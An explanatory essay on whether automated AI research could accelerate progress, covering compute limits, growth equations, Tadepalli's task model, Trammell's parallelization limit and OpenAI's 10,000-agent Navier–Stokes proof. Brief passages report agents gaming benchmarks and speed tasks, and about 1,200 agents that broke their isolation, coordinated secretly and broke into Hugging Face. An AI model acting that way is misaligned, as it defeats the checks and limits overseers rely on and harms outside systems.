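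Researchers can already predict some aspects of a large model's performance from very small ones. Chan and colleagues think further research could improve such predictions, but they note that the transformer brings large gains when training uses a lot of computing power and relatively small ones when it uses little. Someone who had tested it only on a small scale could easily have underestimated it.

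Agents can also get more from each experiment by choosing their experiments well. If the best model's advantage over human experts in Jaffe and Sherburn's test carried over to a whole company, it would be like doubling the supply of chips for experiments. But that test used small problems with clear scores, and the model would have to keep improving its choices for the effect to continue.

Round-the-clock labour helps most directly by keeping chips busy. Denain and Wu note that research tends to use chips less efficiently than final training runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. An agent can restart a crashed experiment in the middle of the night. As an illustration, if experiment chips stood idle 30% of the time, keeping them fully busy would yield 43% more experiments. A company can make that gain only once, because chips that are always running have no idle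 time left to use.

More efficient training software may not solve the problem. If it halves the cost of an experiment, it also halves the cost of training a leading model, and the company will probably spend the saving on training a more capable one. An experiment scaled to match that model would then cost as much as before. Advances that need no experiments would avoid the problem, as would research directions that need less computing.

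Buying more chips would relieve the shortage, but not quickly. Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in the scale of computing adds about a year to the time needed to acquire it. In the meantime, a company can give more chips to its agents only by taking them from experiments, or vice versa.

### Training runs that last for months

Some work takes a long time even when chips are available. Chan and colleagues report that training a leading model can take three months or more. Extra researchers can improve the code, but once the run has started, they mostly have to wait for it to finish.

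Suppose each generation of a company's models takes a year, with nine months of research followed by three months of training. If agents cut the research time to zero, a generation would still take three months. Twenty million agents could therefore speed up the cycle no more than fourfold, unless they also made training faster.

Epoch AI found that the training time of leading language models had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It expects this growth to stop around 2027, because runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. A company that starts later can use better chips and software, and may overtake one that started earlier.

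Simple arithmetic gives about the same limit. Epoch AI estimates that software efficiency triples each year and that the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold, so training gets about four times cheaper each year. If a run has to finish by a fixed date, making it longer gives it more time but means starting earlier, with worse technology. What a run of *T* years achieves is therefore proportional to *T* ÷ 4.05^*T*, and the best length is 1 ÷ ln 4.05 years, or about eight and a half months.

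By the same formula, if AI research made software ten times more efficient every year instead of three times, the best run would last between four and five months. The waiting time therefore depends partly on the present pace of research, and successful automation would shorten it but not eliminate it.

More efficient training also lets a company train a model to a given level of ability sooner. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that software improvements double training efficiency about every four and a half months. After one doubling, a company could repeat a three-month training run in six weeks on the same chips. But the new model would only match the old one, and the company would have to use some of the saved time for further training to get a better one.

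A company can avoid full training runs for a while by repeatedly improving the same model through post-training, or by improving its harness. AIDE² took only eight days to produce a better research agent because it never retrained a model. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how far such methods can go. They found no direct evidence on how much slow processes like training would hold back an otherwise automated laboratory.

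## Can many weaker researchers do the work of a better one?

The throughput view depends on the assumption that researchers' work can be added together, so that enough weaker researchers can match a stronger one. Economists usually make the same assumption when they model AI research. If it were false, a company that could run thousands of artificial researchers would gain little from them.

### The standard growth equation

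Most of these models build on an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for innovation in general. Applied to AI, it is:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

*A* is the quality of AI software, d*A*/d*t* is the pace at which it improves, and *E* is the amount of research labour, human or artificial. One way to measure *A* is by how little computing power it takes to train a model to a fixed standard. Better software cut the computing power needed to train a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

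The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. Doubling the labour doubles the pace if λ is 1, but a lower λ means that some of the extra researchers repeat others' work. With λ = 0.5, the pace rises with the square root of labour, so a hundred times the labour gives ten times the pace. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI does all of the research, efficiency gains at today's rate would multiply the automated workforce by a hundred within months or years.

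They also consider the reverse, and expect that AI progress would slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers or if today's researchers worked at a tenth of their speed. With λ = 0.5, having a tenth as many researchers would cut the pace to about a third, because they would duplicate less work, while having researchers work at a tenth of their speed would cut it to a tenth. By the same reasoning, one team working at ten times human speed is worth a hundred teams working at human speed, as long as experiments can keep up.

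The exponent β (beta) reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find. Researchers can discover each idea only once, and they have already used up some of the easy ones in AI, such as removing duplicated text from training data. If β is 1, each doubling of software quality halves the percentage growth that the same labour can produce. With β at 1 and λ at 0.5, a company would need four times the labour after each doubling to keep software quality growing at the same rate. The ratio λ ÷ β, often called *r*, affects how fast a takeoff could be.

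With these values, if the present staff would double software quality in a year, a hundred times the labour would improve it elevenfold. By the end of that year, however, quality would be growing slightly more slowly in percentage terms than before the extra labour arrived. A single large batch of copies therefore gives a burst of progress, but lasting acceleration requires the workforce to keep growing or improving.

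### Would enough beginners equal a leading researcher?

The equation adds all research labour into one total, *E*, in which someone half as productive counts as half a researcher. Karthik Tadepalli of the AI governance research organisation GovAI objects to this in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. His example is Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If the equation is right, enough first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Radford. If he is as productive as 10,000 of them, 10,001 would outperform him.

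Tadepalli rightly calls it implausible that many weaker researchers could do the work of a better one. If no first-year student can see why a promising design keeps failing, adding more first-year students doesn't help. Students do vary much more than copies of one model, so a few in a group of 10,000 may turn out to be exceptional.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* makes the same assumption in its formula for the useful labour that AI provides, *C*^γ × *K*, where *C* is the model's capability and *K* is the computing power that runs it. The exponent γ (gamma) sets how much extra computing power a gain in capability is worth. The paper defines *C* as *e* raised to the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Older estimates imply a γ of about 0.15 to 0.3, which makes one more point on the index worth as much as running 16%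 to 35% more copies of the model.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If the two models cost the same to run, the formula implies that between 11 and about 120 copies of the older model could do the work of the newer one. That may be true of routine work, but it can't be true of tasks the older model never gets right. In a July note on measuring ability, METR (2026) reports that new models typically reach some scores that were almost impossible for earlier models, however much was spent, which is some reason to think such tasks are common.

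Tadepalli's own model separates the tasks that AI can do from those it can't. Within a task, he still assumes that a larger amount of adequate work can substitute for outstanding work. He concedes that his objection applies there too, but finds the assumption easier to accept for a single task than for research as a whole.

### When repeated attempts work

Suppose a weak researcher has a 2% chance of solving a problem in one attempt. If attempts are independent, the chance that 100 of them all fail is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so at least one succeeds 87% of the time. It takes about 35 of these researchers to match a better one with a 50% chance. If each weak researcher's chance is only 0.1%, it takes nearly 700.

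More attempts help a weak agent only if it has some chance of solving the problems it usually fails. An agent that solves 2% of a set of 100 problems might have a 2% chance on each, in which case 100 attempts at every problem would solve about 87 of them. Or it might always solve the same two and never any of the others, so 100 attempts would still solve only two. The average score is the same in both cases, so a company has to repeat the test to find out which kind of agent it has.

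Someone also has to recognise the successful attempts. Suppose 2% of attempts succeed, and a checker passes every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, it passes about two right answers and five wrong ones, so only about 29% of the accepted answers are right. More attempts don't improve this share, since out of 10,000 the checker would pass about 200 right answers and 490 wrong ones.

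The table gives the share of accepted answers that are right for several success rates and checkers.

| Chance of success per attempt | Checker passes 5% of wrong answers | 0.5% | 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 2% | 29% | 80% | 98% |
| 0.2% | 4% | 29% | 80% |

A researcher who is ten times less likely to succeed needs a checker that makes about a tenth as many mistakes. Using many weaker researchers in place of a better one therefore moves much of the difficulty from doing the work to checking it. A second check can help a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. In the 2% example, two independent checks that each pass 5% of wrong answers would raise the share of accepted answers that are correct from 29% to 89%. Two copies of the same model would probably miss many of the same errors, so the second check would help much less.

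In AI research, the checker is often a benchmark score that varies from one training run to the next. If a company trained 100 models in exactly the same way, the best would typically score about 2.5 standard deviations above the average by luck alone. So extra attempts can produce false discoveries as well as real ones. The agents in Owen and Bye's test took advantage of this variation by rerunning nearly identical training until they got a better score.

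### When more attempts add nothing

Making more attempts at a task doesn't help if each attempt has no chance of success. Much of the evidence about current agents suggests that many tasks are like this for them. In *Expenditure on Agents*, Tom Cunningham (2026) observes that agents can generally either do a task more cheaply than people or can't do it at all. If agents could usually complete hard tasks by making enough cheap attempts, they would complete many tasks at a higher cost than people, but Cunningham finds relatively few such tasks.

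The philosopher Toby Ord points to a similar pattern in METR's results for GPT-5. Hiring a software engineer for an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as for a one-hour task, and people can keep doing longer tasks for more pay. Spending more on tokens also lets agents do longer tasks, but the length they can manage eventually levels off.

METR (2026) tried to find that limit in AI research by estimating an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become more cost-effective than agents. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. Each further 1% improvement to the record now costs very roughly $2,500 of human labour. According to The Decoder, some agents had horizons in the low thousands of dollars, compared with an estimated $250,000 of total human effort on the speedrun. Those agents therefore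 became less cost-effective than people at about the cost of one more 1% improvement.

The newest models METR tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and stronger models have come out since. These might well have much higher horizons, but that would be a gain in quality. It wouldn't show that the company could have got the same result by running more copies of the older models.

Cunningham and Manish Shetty, also of METR, compare this kind of research to picking apples. *Does AI speed up research?* describes an agent in their model as a robot that picks every apple up to a certain height, including some that people have missed, but can't reach the rest. In March 2026, agents seemed able to find improvements to leading algorithms that would take a professional about a week. On this model, more agents of the same ability would find such improvements sooner, but only a more capable agent would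 find harder ones.

This evidence mostly concerns individual agents with larger budgets. A group that divides up a problem and shares its findings might do better, because one agent's partial result can give another a chance at solving something it couldn't have solved alone. So it matters how many agents can usefully work together.

### Trammell's limit on working in parallel

With λ at 0.5, the standard equation has strongly diminishing returns to labour but no limit, so a company could reach any pace of research by adding enough researchers. Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues against this in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), an article summarising his paper *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*.

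He starts by distinguishing goods from ideas. A factory with twice the workers, machines and land can produce twice as much by repeating what it already does. But if two research teams produce the same blueprint, the second copy is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers speed up progress only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

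Trammell illustrates the limit with a robot factory whose engineers are trying to double its productivity. They couldn't do it in ten minutes, however many of today's engineers joined the team. They have to identify possible improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. A good enough simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but without one, extra engineers would just have to wait.

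Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology", meaning anything that helps researchers divide, carry out, coordinate and combine their work. His example from AI is Anthropic's system of agent teams. In his model, the effective amount of research is the smaller of the labour available and the labour that current parallelization technology can use.

Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and adds 20 million artificial ones. With λ = 0.5, the standard equation gives about 141 times the original pace. If current tools can coordinate only 50,000 researchers, the pace is only about 7 times the original, and the other 19.95 million add nothing until the tools improve.

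Better AI would also improve the tools, so the limit would rise over time. What happens after AI research becomes automatic then depends on how fast it rises. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

1. Parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of research labour. The limit never matters, and the standard result holds.
2. It improves faster than AI software in general but more slowly than the supply of labour. There is still an intelligence explosion, but a slower one.
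3. It improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may make that growth faster, but it doesn't keep accelerating.

Economists who predict an intelligence explosion usually ask whether software has historically improved faster than the research effort going into it. In Trammell's model, that is necessary for an explosion on fixed resources but no longer sufficient. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) makes a related criticism of the standard equation, attributing its lack of a final limit on software quality to its simple mathematical form. The paper predicts that a minimum time per generation would eventually turn acceleration into steady, though very fast, growth.

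#### What limits AI research

Trammell identifies two obstacles in AI research. The first is that training runs and experiments contain computations that have to wait for earlier ones, so extra chips let a company run more experiments at once but not finish any of them sooner. The second is that the company can't avoid the wait by trying every possible model at once. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion weights could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models, far too many to store.

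The other obstacle is coordination. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid overlapping plans, learn from one another's results and combine their work. This may be much easier for them than for people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs. Trammell expects a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together when machines replace people, though he stresses that the jump is finite.

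The similarity between copies could also slow research. Trammell argues that even if every copy of Claude Fable 5 were as smart as Einstein, the copies would have much the same biases, and a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Trammell thinks companies could eventually make their models more varied than any human team, because retraining an artificial network is far easier than changing a brain.

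The robot factory is a convincing argument that some limit exists, but it doesn't show how high the limit is. A company whose tools could coordinate ten million agents might not notice it for years. Trammell says researchers have barely studied the question. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, for a fixed time, to see when extra agents begin to duplicate work or interfere with one another. He also suggests studying past improvements to see which ones people could have discovered at the same time and which depended on earlier ones.

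### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The largest coordinated effort so far was in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, with speeds that become infinite. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that it was one of six remaining Millennium Prize Problems. The group that found the solution had about 10,000 agents working at once.

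OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that on 1 September, after hearing rumours that two of the prize problems had been solved, staff set groups of agents to work on all the open ones. Agents could message others in their own group. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth, while others tried to prove that it can break down.

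Staff also gave the agents some easier problems, including a version of the question for fluids with no viscosity, which uses the Euler equations. Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It encouraged groups to try different approaches, and later used its coding tool Codex to share each group's most useful insights with the others. The proof came about 88 hours after the start.

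If all 10,000 agents worked the whole time, they put in 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time work for one person. They sent 2.7 million messages and generated about 130 billion tokens, which is around three messages an hour per agent and 48,000 tokens per message. They therefore seem to have spent most of their effort on their own work. Executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

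The result is good evidence that thousands of agents can contribute to one project within days, at least in mathematics, but much weaker evidence that using more agents can make up for less capable ones. The agents ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and the company switched to a further-trained version partway through. OpenAI didn't report trying the same problem with 1,000 of these agents, or with 100,000 weaker ones. The Euler result, which took the equivalent of at most about two and a half years of full-time work, suggests that the quality of the model mattered a lot.

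People did some of the coordinating too. They noticed that the Euler solution made Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved the agents to it, and arranged for groups to exchange ideas. Such decisions would matter more with a larger group, since a bad decision would waste more work.

Agents can also coordinate when nobody wants them to. Chan and colleagues describe roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to do security tests in isolation from one another. Instead, they communicated over a makeshift message board and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This suggests that agents can sometimes organise themselves without purpose-built tools, though breaking into a computer system is a more clearly defined goal than most research. Maier's 936 agents had a much more open-ended aim and produced few new ideas.

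### Why proofs suit large numbers better than AI research does

The Navier–Stokes agents could use Lean, a program that checks every logical step of a proof and almost never passes a faulty one. After they found the proof, GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean's language and verify it. In the earlier example, replacing the checker that passes 5% of wrong answers with one like Lean would raise the share of accepted answers that are right from 29% to nearly 100%, even if each attempt were far less likely to succeed. People still have to make sure the formal statement matches the question they meant to ask, but they can do that without following the whole proof.

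Reliable checking also makes it easier to combine work. A long proof consists of smaller results, and once one agent has proved a result, any other agent can use it without trusting the agent that proved it. Findings in AI research are less safe to build on. One agent may report that a new mix of data improves a model, but the gain may be luck, or may disappear when a second agent changes the training method. If a thousand agents report small gains, someone has to test many of those gains together.

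Attempts in AI research are also more expensive, since most need chips to run an experiment as well as the agent. Small experiments can give misleading results, so a company can't be sure it has found the right answer until it trains a much larger model.

A mathematician working on a prize problem also starts with an exact statement of what would count as a solution, which open-ended AI research lacks. But some AI research resembles mathematics. A program can test a proposed speedup by comparing the new code's output with the original's and timing both, so many mediocre attempts may be enough to find a good one. This check can fail, since the AIDE² agents sometimes gamed their code-speed tasks, but it's much better than any check available for a new model design.

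*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* therefore predicts that AI will help most where results cost little to check, such as making models less expensive to run or getting better answers from existing ones. It predicts less help with new architectures, the basic designs of models, because they cost much more to test. A company with millions of moderately able agents might then make its current models much cheaper to run quite quickly, but still depend on its best researchers, human or artificial, to design the next ones.

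## What if AI can do most research tasks but not all?

Suppose a research project takes people 100 days, and AI agents learn to do 90 days' worth of it almost instantly. The project still takes 10 days, because people do the rest at their old pace. More or faster agents can't shorten it further.

### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers know this limit as Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of a job gets *s* times faster, the whole job gets faster by a factor of

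1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

The overall speedup never exceeds 1 ÷ (1 − *p*), which is 10 in the example, however large *s* is. Most of the gain comes from the first increases in *s*. Agents that do their part ten times faster than people cut the project from 100 days to 19, and agents that are a hundred times faster cut it to about 11.

In 1967, Gene Amdahl argued against computers built from many processors in *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities*. About 40% of the instructions computers executed were housekeeping, such as moving data around, which seemingly had to be done one step at a time. That alone would limit the speedup to 2.5 times. Amdahl thought a specialized machine might halve the housekeeping but was very unlikely to cut it to a third, so he put the limit at five to seven times.

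Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same size. In the 1980s, computer scientists with massively parallel machines replied that people with more processors usually take on bigger problems. Researchers may do the same with AI. Someone who spends a morning choosing an experiment could have agents run a hundred variants of it instead of one, so the project would take just as long but produce more. How much more depends on how well extra work on some tasks can make up for a shortage of work on others, and Amdahl's law doesn't account for that.

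### Research as a set of tasks

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) allows for the possibility that AI can do only some research tasks. It treats new ideas as the product of many different tasks. People do each task until a machine can do it, and then concentrate on the tasks that remain. Machines already do some of economists' work, such as fetching data and solving equations. But people still decide which matrix to invert, even though a computer can invert it very quickly, as Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*.

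The model treats tasks as "weak links", meaning that doing more of one only partly makes up for doing too little of another. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Aghion and colleagues point out that computers became about a hundred billion times faster after the Second World War, but economic growth did not speed up to match.

In a model where ideas keep getting harder to find, research gets a one-off boost if machines take over a batch of tasks and then no more, and growth later returns to its old rate. If machines instead take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, growth can stay steady without any new researchers, because the existing ones concentrate on fewer tasks. A thousand researchers spread over 100 tasks come to ten per task, but once people are needed for only ten tasks, there are a hundred researchers on each. If the slowest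 tasks hold back overall progress, though, growth explodes in this model only when machines do every task.

Some historical evidence suggests that the range of automated tasks matters. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate that the US private business sector would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023 if machines had improved as fast as they actually did but had never moved beyond the tasks they did in 1950. The estimate is rough, partly because they relied on ChatGPT to work out which tasks machines had taken over and when.

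Jones and Tonetti also project future growth, and find that it explodes only when machines take over the last weak links. Even if the whole economy automated as fast as the computer industry has, that wouldn't happen until around 2060. But their projection includes physical work such as building and nursing, so it is weak evidence of how quickly AI could take over research done on computers.

### Capability sets a ceiling

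Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October 2026, applies the task model to AI research. It separates progress in capability from progress in efficiency. Capability, written α, is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is the amount of useful work AI does on those tasks per unit of inference compute. The model holds chips and human staff fixed, so a gain in efficiency has the same effect as adding artificial researchers. Roughly, capability matters more under the generality view, and efficiency matters more under the throughput view.

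Suppose efficiency were unlimited, so that AI could supply any amount of work on the tasks within its ability. All *L* human researchers would move to the other tasks, and research would rise to a ceiling of

*L* × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

Here σ measures how easily one research task can substitute for another, whereas Whitfill and Wu's σ was about computing power and labour. If σ is near zero, tasks are like the parts of a car, where extra wheels don't make up for a missing engine. As σ approaches 1, extra work on one task makes up for more of the shortage of work on others. For instance, thousands of tests might partly make up for having no good theory of which design will work.

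The table gives the ceiling as a multiple of what the same researchers could do without AI.

| Share of tasks AI can do | σ near 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 | σ = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 6 | 59 |
| 80% | 5 | 25 | 62 | 13,000 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 370 | 760,000 |

With σ near zero, the ceiling equals Amdahl's limit. When AI does 90% of tasks, the whole gain comes from having ten times as many people on each remaining task. With σ at 0.61, the abundance of work on the automated tasks multiplies that tenfold gain by about 37.

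The tenfold gain assumes that any researcher can do any task. An engineer whose coding is taken over by agents may not be good at choosing research problems, in which case the maximum gain is lower. Duplicated effort also reduces the gain. If λ is 0.5, multiplying research effort by 370 multiplies the pace of progress by about 19.

Tadepalli uses 0.61 as the main value of σ and considers values from 0 to 0.83. The 0.61 comes from an Epoch AI model of automation across the economy, since nobody has estimated σ for research tasks. Over that range, the ceiling at 90% runs from 10 to 760,000, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, under this formula, AI that can do most research tasks could produce anything from a useful speedup to an enormous one, depending on the unknown value of σ.

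### Why neither kind of progress replaces the other

How close research gets to the ceiling depends on how much work AI supplies. The next table shows research output, calculated from Tadepalli's full formula with σ at 0.61, again as a multiple of what people could do alone.

| AI labour compared with human labour | AI can do 50% of tasks | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
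| 1,000 times | 5.8 | 207 | 960 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 370 | 134,000 |

When AI can do only half the tasks, a hundredfold increase in AI labour raises research by about a third, because the remaining human tasks hold back the rest. But when AI labour is only ten times human labour, going from 90% of tasks to 99% adds nothing, because the same chips have to cover more tasks. People and AI together supply the work of 11 researchers for every human researcher, and no division of tasks can get more than that from them.

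For self-sustaining acceleration, both have to keep improving fast enough. Each doubling of all the research effort so far must more than double the AI labour that the fixed stock of chips supplies. It must also more than double the ceiling. Tadepalli calls the number of doublings in each case the efficiency returns and the capability returns:

efficiency returns = λη ÷ β

capability returns = λμ ÷ ((1 − σ)β)

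When AI technology improves by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%. The other two parameters are the usual ones for duplicated effort and for how fast ideas get harder to find. Both returns must be above 1 for progress to accelerate, and the lower one determines how strongly it accelerates in the long run.

People always keep some tasks in this model, so full automation isn't required. With σ at 0.61, the ceiling doubles each time the human share of tasks falls by about 24%, as when it goes from 20% to 15%, and then to 12%. With σ near zero, the share would have to halve for each doubling. Aghion and colleagues found only steady growth in a similar case because they assumed machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining tasks each year. In Tadepalli's model, automation speeds up when AI progress does.

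This result depends on the human share of tasks continuing to shrink. If people permanently kept 5% of the tasks, perhaps because nobody could train a machine to do them, acceleration would eventually stop, though possibly after a great deal of progress. The ceiling would be about 20 times human-only research with σ near zero, and about 2,200 times with σ at 0.61.

The equations also imply that if acceleration sustains itself, AI becomes infinitely good within a finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* includes a minimum time per generation, which rules that out, although progress could still accelerate for a while.

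### Have recent improvements been fast enough?

Tadepalli estimates both returns from recent trends. The efficiency estimate compares how fast the computing power needed for a given result falls with how fast research effort grows. The computing power needed falls by a factor of about 2.5 a year on average, and the staff of leading AI companies, a proxy for research effort, has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year. Converted to logarithms, the rates are 0.92 and 0.86, so the efficiency returns are 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07. Each doubling of research effort has made AI about 2.1 times as efficient, when a little over 2 is enough.

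The capability returns, at 3.45, leave a much larger margin. Each doubling of effort has shrunk the share of tasks only humans can do by a factor of about 2.5 and raised the ceiling about elevenfold.

To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew all six inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times.

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions met | 49% |
| Only the capability condition met | 37% |
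| Only the efficiency condition met | 7% |
| Neither condition met | 7% |

Tadepalli stresses that the 49% isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion. It depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, and the model leaves out several factors that could matter. The finding that efficiency is the tighter limit is firmer, since efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of draws.

Efficiency returns are about as likely to be below 1 as above it. The average rate of progress comes from four estimates that differ by more than a factor of ten. The most relevant one for the model measures how fast the computing power required to run AI at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions has fallen, which other researchers inferred from the prices of open-weight models. Tadepalli gives this estimate half the weight and splits the rest among the other three, which are based on training.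 Using only the estimate for running AI would give efficiency returns of 1.36, while weighting all four equally would give 0.92, just below the threshold of 1.

The measure of research effort matters just as much. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector have grown by only about 23% a year, and using that figure would put efficiency returns above 4. Headcount at the leading companies is a better guide to the research behind the leading models, but it includes people who are not researchers. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, while knowing all five other inputs exactly would remove 24%.

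### Can the length of a task measure the share AI can do?

The capability estimate depends on how fast α is rising, and no public record of AI research tasks shows this. Anthropic has catalogued its own research tasks but published only totals. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons instead. He assumes that AI can do every task that takes a skilled person up to a certain amount of time, and none that takes longer. He also weights each task by its hours, so a ten-hour task counts ten times as much as a one-hour task.

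The last assumption is about how many long tasks there are. Above four hours, Tadepalli fits a curve in which the share of all work that belongs to tasks longer than *T* hours is proportional to *T*^−1.31. On this curve, each time AI's time horizon doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. If people still did half of all research work, one doubling would leave them with 20%, and a second with 8%.

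Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to more computing power for training. A software-driven explosion would have to happen without that extra computing power. At the recent pace, software progress alone would shrink the share of tasks that only humans can do by about 69% a year.

The curve is based on little data. METR's set has 96 suitable tasks with measured times, only 15 take longer than four hours, and the longest takes 18.5 hours. AI research includes projects that last for months, so applying the curve to it means extrapolating far beyond the data. Fitting the curve only to task lengths of one hour or more lowers the exponent from 1.31 to 0.52, in which case doubling the horizon lets AI take over only 30% of the remaining work.

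The capability condition still holds if only one of these inputs takes its pessimistic value. Capability returns are about 1.4 with the exponent at 0.52, and about the same with σ near zero and the original exponent. If both pessimistic values are right, returns fall to about 0.5 and the condition fails.

More fundamentally, length may not separate the tasks AI can do from those it can't. A senior researcher might take an hour to see that a six-month project is likely to fail, but an AI with a one-month time horizon hasn't necessarily learned to do the same. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, unlike the decisions that agents have struggled with in open-ended research. If such decisions make up a roughly constant part of research, time horizons could keep doubling while the share that only humans can do barely changes.

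Using a 50% success rate to define the time horizon is less of a concern. The horizon at 80% is much shorter, but it has grown at the same rate, and the calculation uses only the growth rate.

### The missing experiments

Tadepalli's model leaves out experiment compute, but its formula shows how much a shortage of experiments could matter. Suppose experiments make up a tenth of all research tasks, a fixed supply of chips keeps the number of useful experiments constant, and AI supplies unlimited work on everything else. Research could then rise at most about 37-fold if σ is 0.61, and hardly at all if σ is near zero. It could pass this ceiling only if researchers learned more from each chip-hour of experiments. Whitfill and Wu's estimates conflict, so they don't establish how low the ceiling would be.

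Counting experiments also lowers the estimate of past returns. AI companies have rapidly increased their experiment compute as well as their staff, and some of the efficiency gains must be due to the extra chips. If experiment compute counts as part of research effort, the logarithm of effort has grown by about 1.15 a year instead of 0.86. The efficiency returns then fall from 1.07 to 0.80 and the capability returns from 3.45 to 2.6. Tadepalli includes this faster growth at the upper end of his range, but in his model a shortage of experiments still can't slow progress.

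The model could also underestimate how far research could speed up. If an AI becomes better than any person at choosing research directions, the model counts this only as more work done on that task. This would be an underestimate if much better choices led to discoveries that no amount of ordinary work would reach.

### Plenty of agents with limited reach

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, ignore efficiency and assume that AI labour is abundant. In the formula behind their apple-picking comparison, people can reach every apple eventually and agents only a share *m*. The fraction of apples left on the tree is

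*m* × e^(−*h*−*a*) + (1 − *m*) × e^(−*h*)

where *h* and *a* are the amounts of human and agent effort, adjusted for how quickly each finds apples. If agents can reach 60% of the apples, unlimited agent effort on an untouched tree leaves 40%. If people have already picked half the apples at every height, it leaves 20%.

Even if agents stay cheap, the company should eventually go back to paying people. Suppose a dollar spent on agents finds the apples they can reach ten times as fast as a dollar spent on people. If *m* is 60%, the company should switch to people once agents have picked about 93% of those apples. People then make progress at the same percentage rate as before, with a jump each time a new generation of AI arrives.

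Cunningham and Shetty give some evidence for this pattern. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent work for about two days on code that trains a small language model. It tried around 700 changes, kept about 20, and sped up the training by about 11%. Karpathy had missed these improvements when working by hand, but did not consider them groundbreaking research. In the NanoGPT speedrun, two patches contributed by AI each saved about 1% of the training time, while Muon, a new training method people developed during the contest, had saved 21%.

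The speedrun comparison is unfair to the agents, because people introduced Muon when the record was still about 31 minutes. The record has since fallen below a minute and a half, which leaves much less to find. Stronger models have also come out since. The estimate that agents could contribute about a week of professional work was rough even at the time, because Cunningham and Shetty put it at about a month in another passage.

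The two models seem to disagree about the main obstacle, which is capability for Cunningham and Shetty and probably efficiency for Tadepalli. Both could be right at different times. If AI labour were already 50 times human labour, then under Tadepalli's formula, greater capability would help until AI could do 98% of tasks. So limited capability could be holding research back now, while efficiency could limit how long any acceleration continues. Agents in the speedrun stopped being worth the money after a few thousand dollars, which suggests they ran out of improvements they could find before the company would have run out of chips.

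The models also differ on whether tasks recur. Tadepalli assumes that research needs the same kinds of tasks again and again, so an agent that can write training code always has more of it to write. In the apple-picking model, each task can be done only once. Apple-picking is probably the better model for optimizing one fixed piece of code, and Tadepalli's for running a laboratory.

AI with limited reach can still produce self-sustaining acceleration. In a second version of their model, Cunningham and Shetty let the agents grow taller as they pick more apples. If there are enough apples just above their reach, each increase in height lets them pick more than enough for the next increase, and growth sustains itself. If the apples there are sparse, each generation gains less than the one before. For acceleration to sustain itself, each doubling of the AI's time horizon has to help build a next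 generation whose horizon more than doubles.

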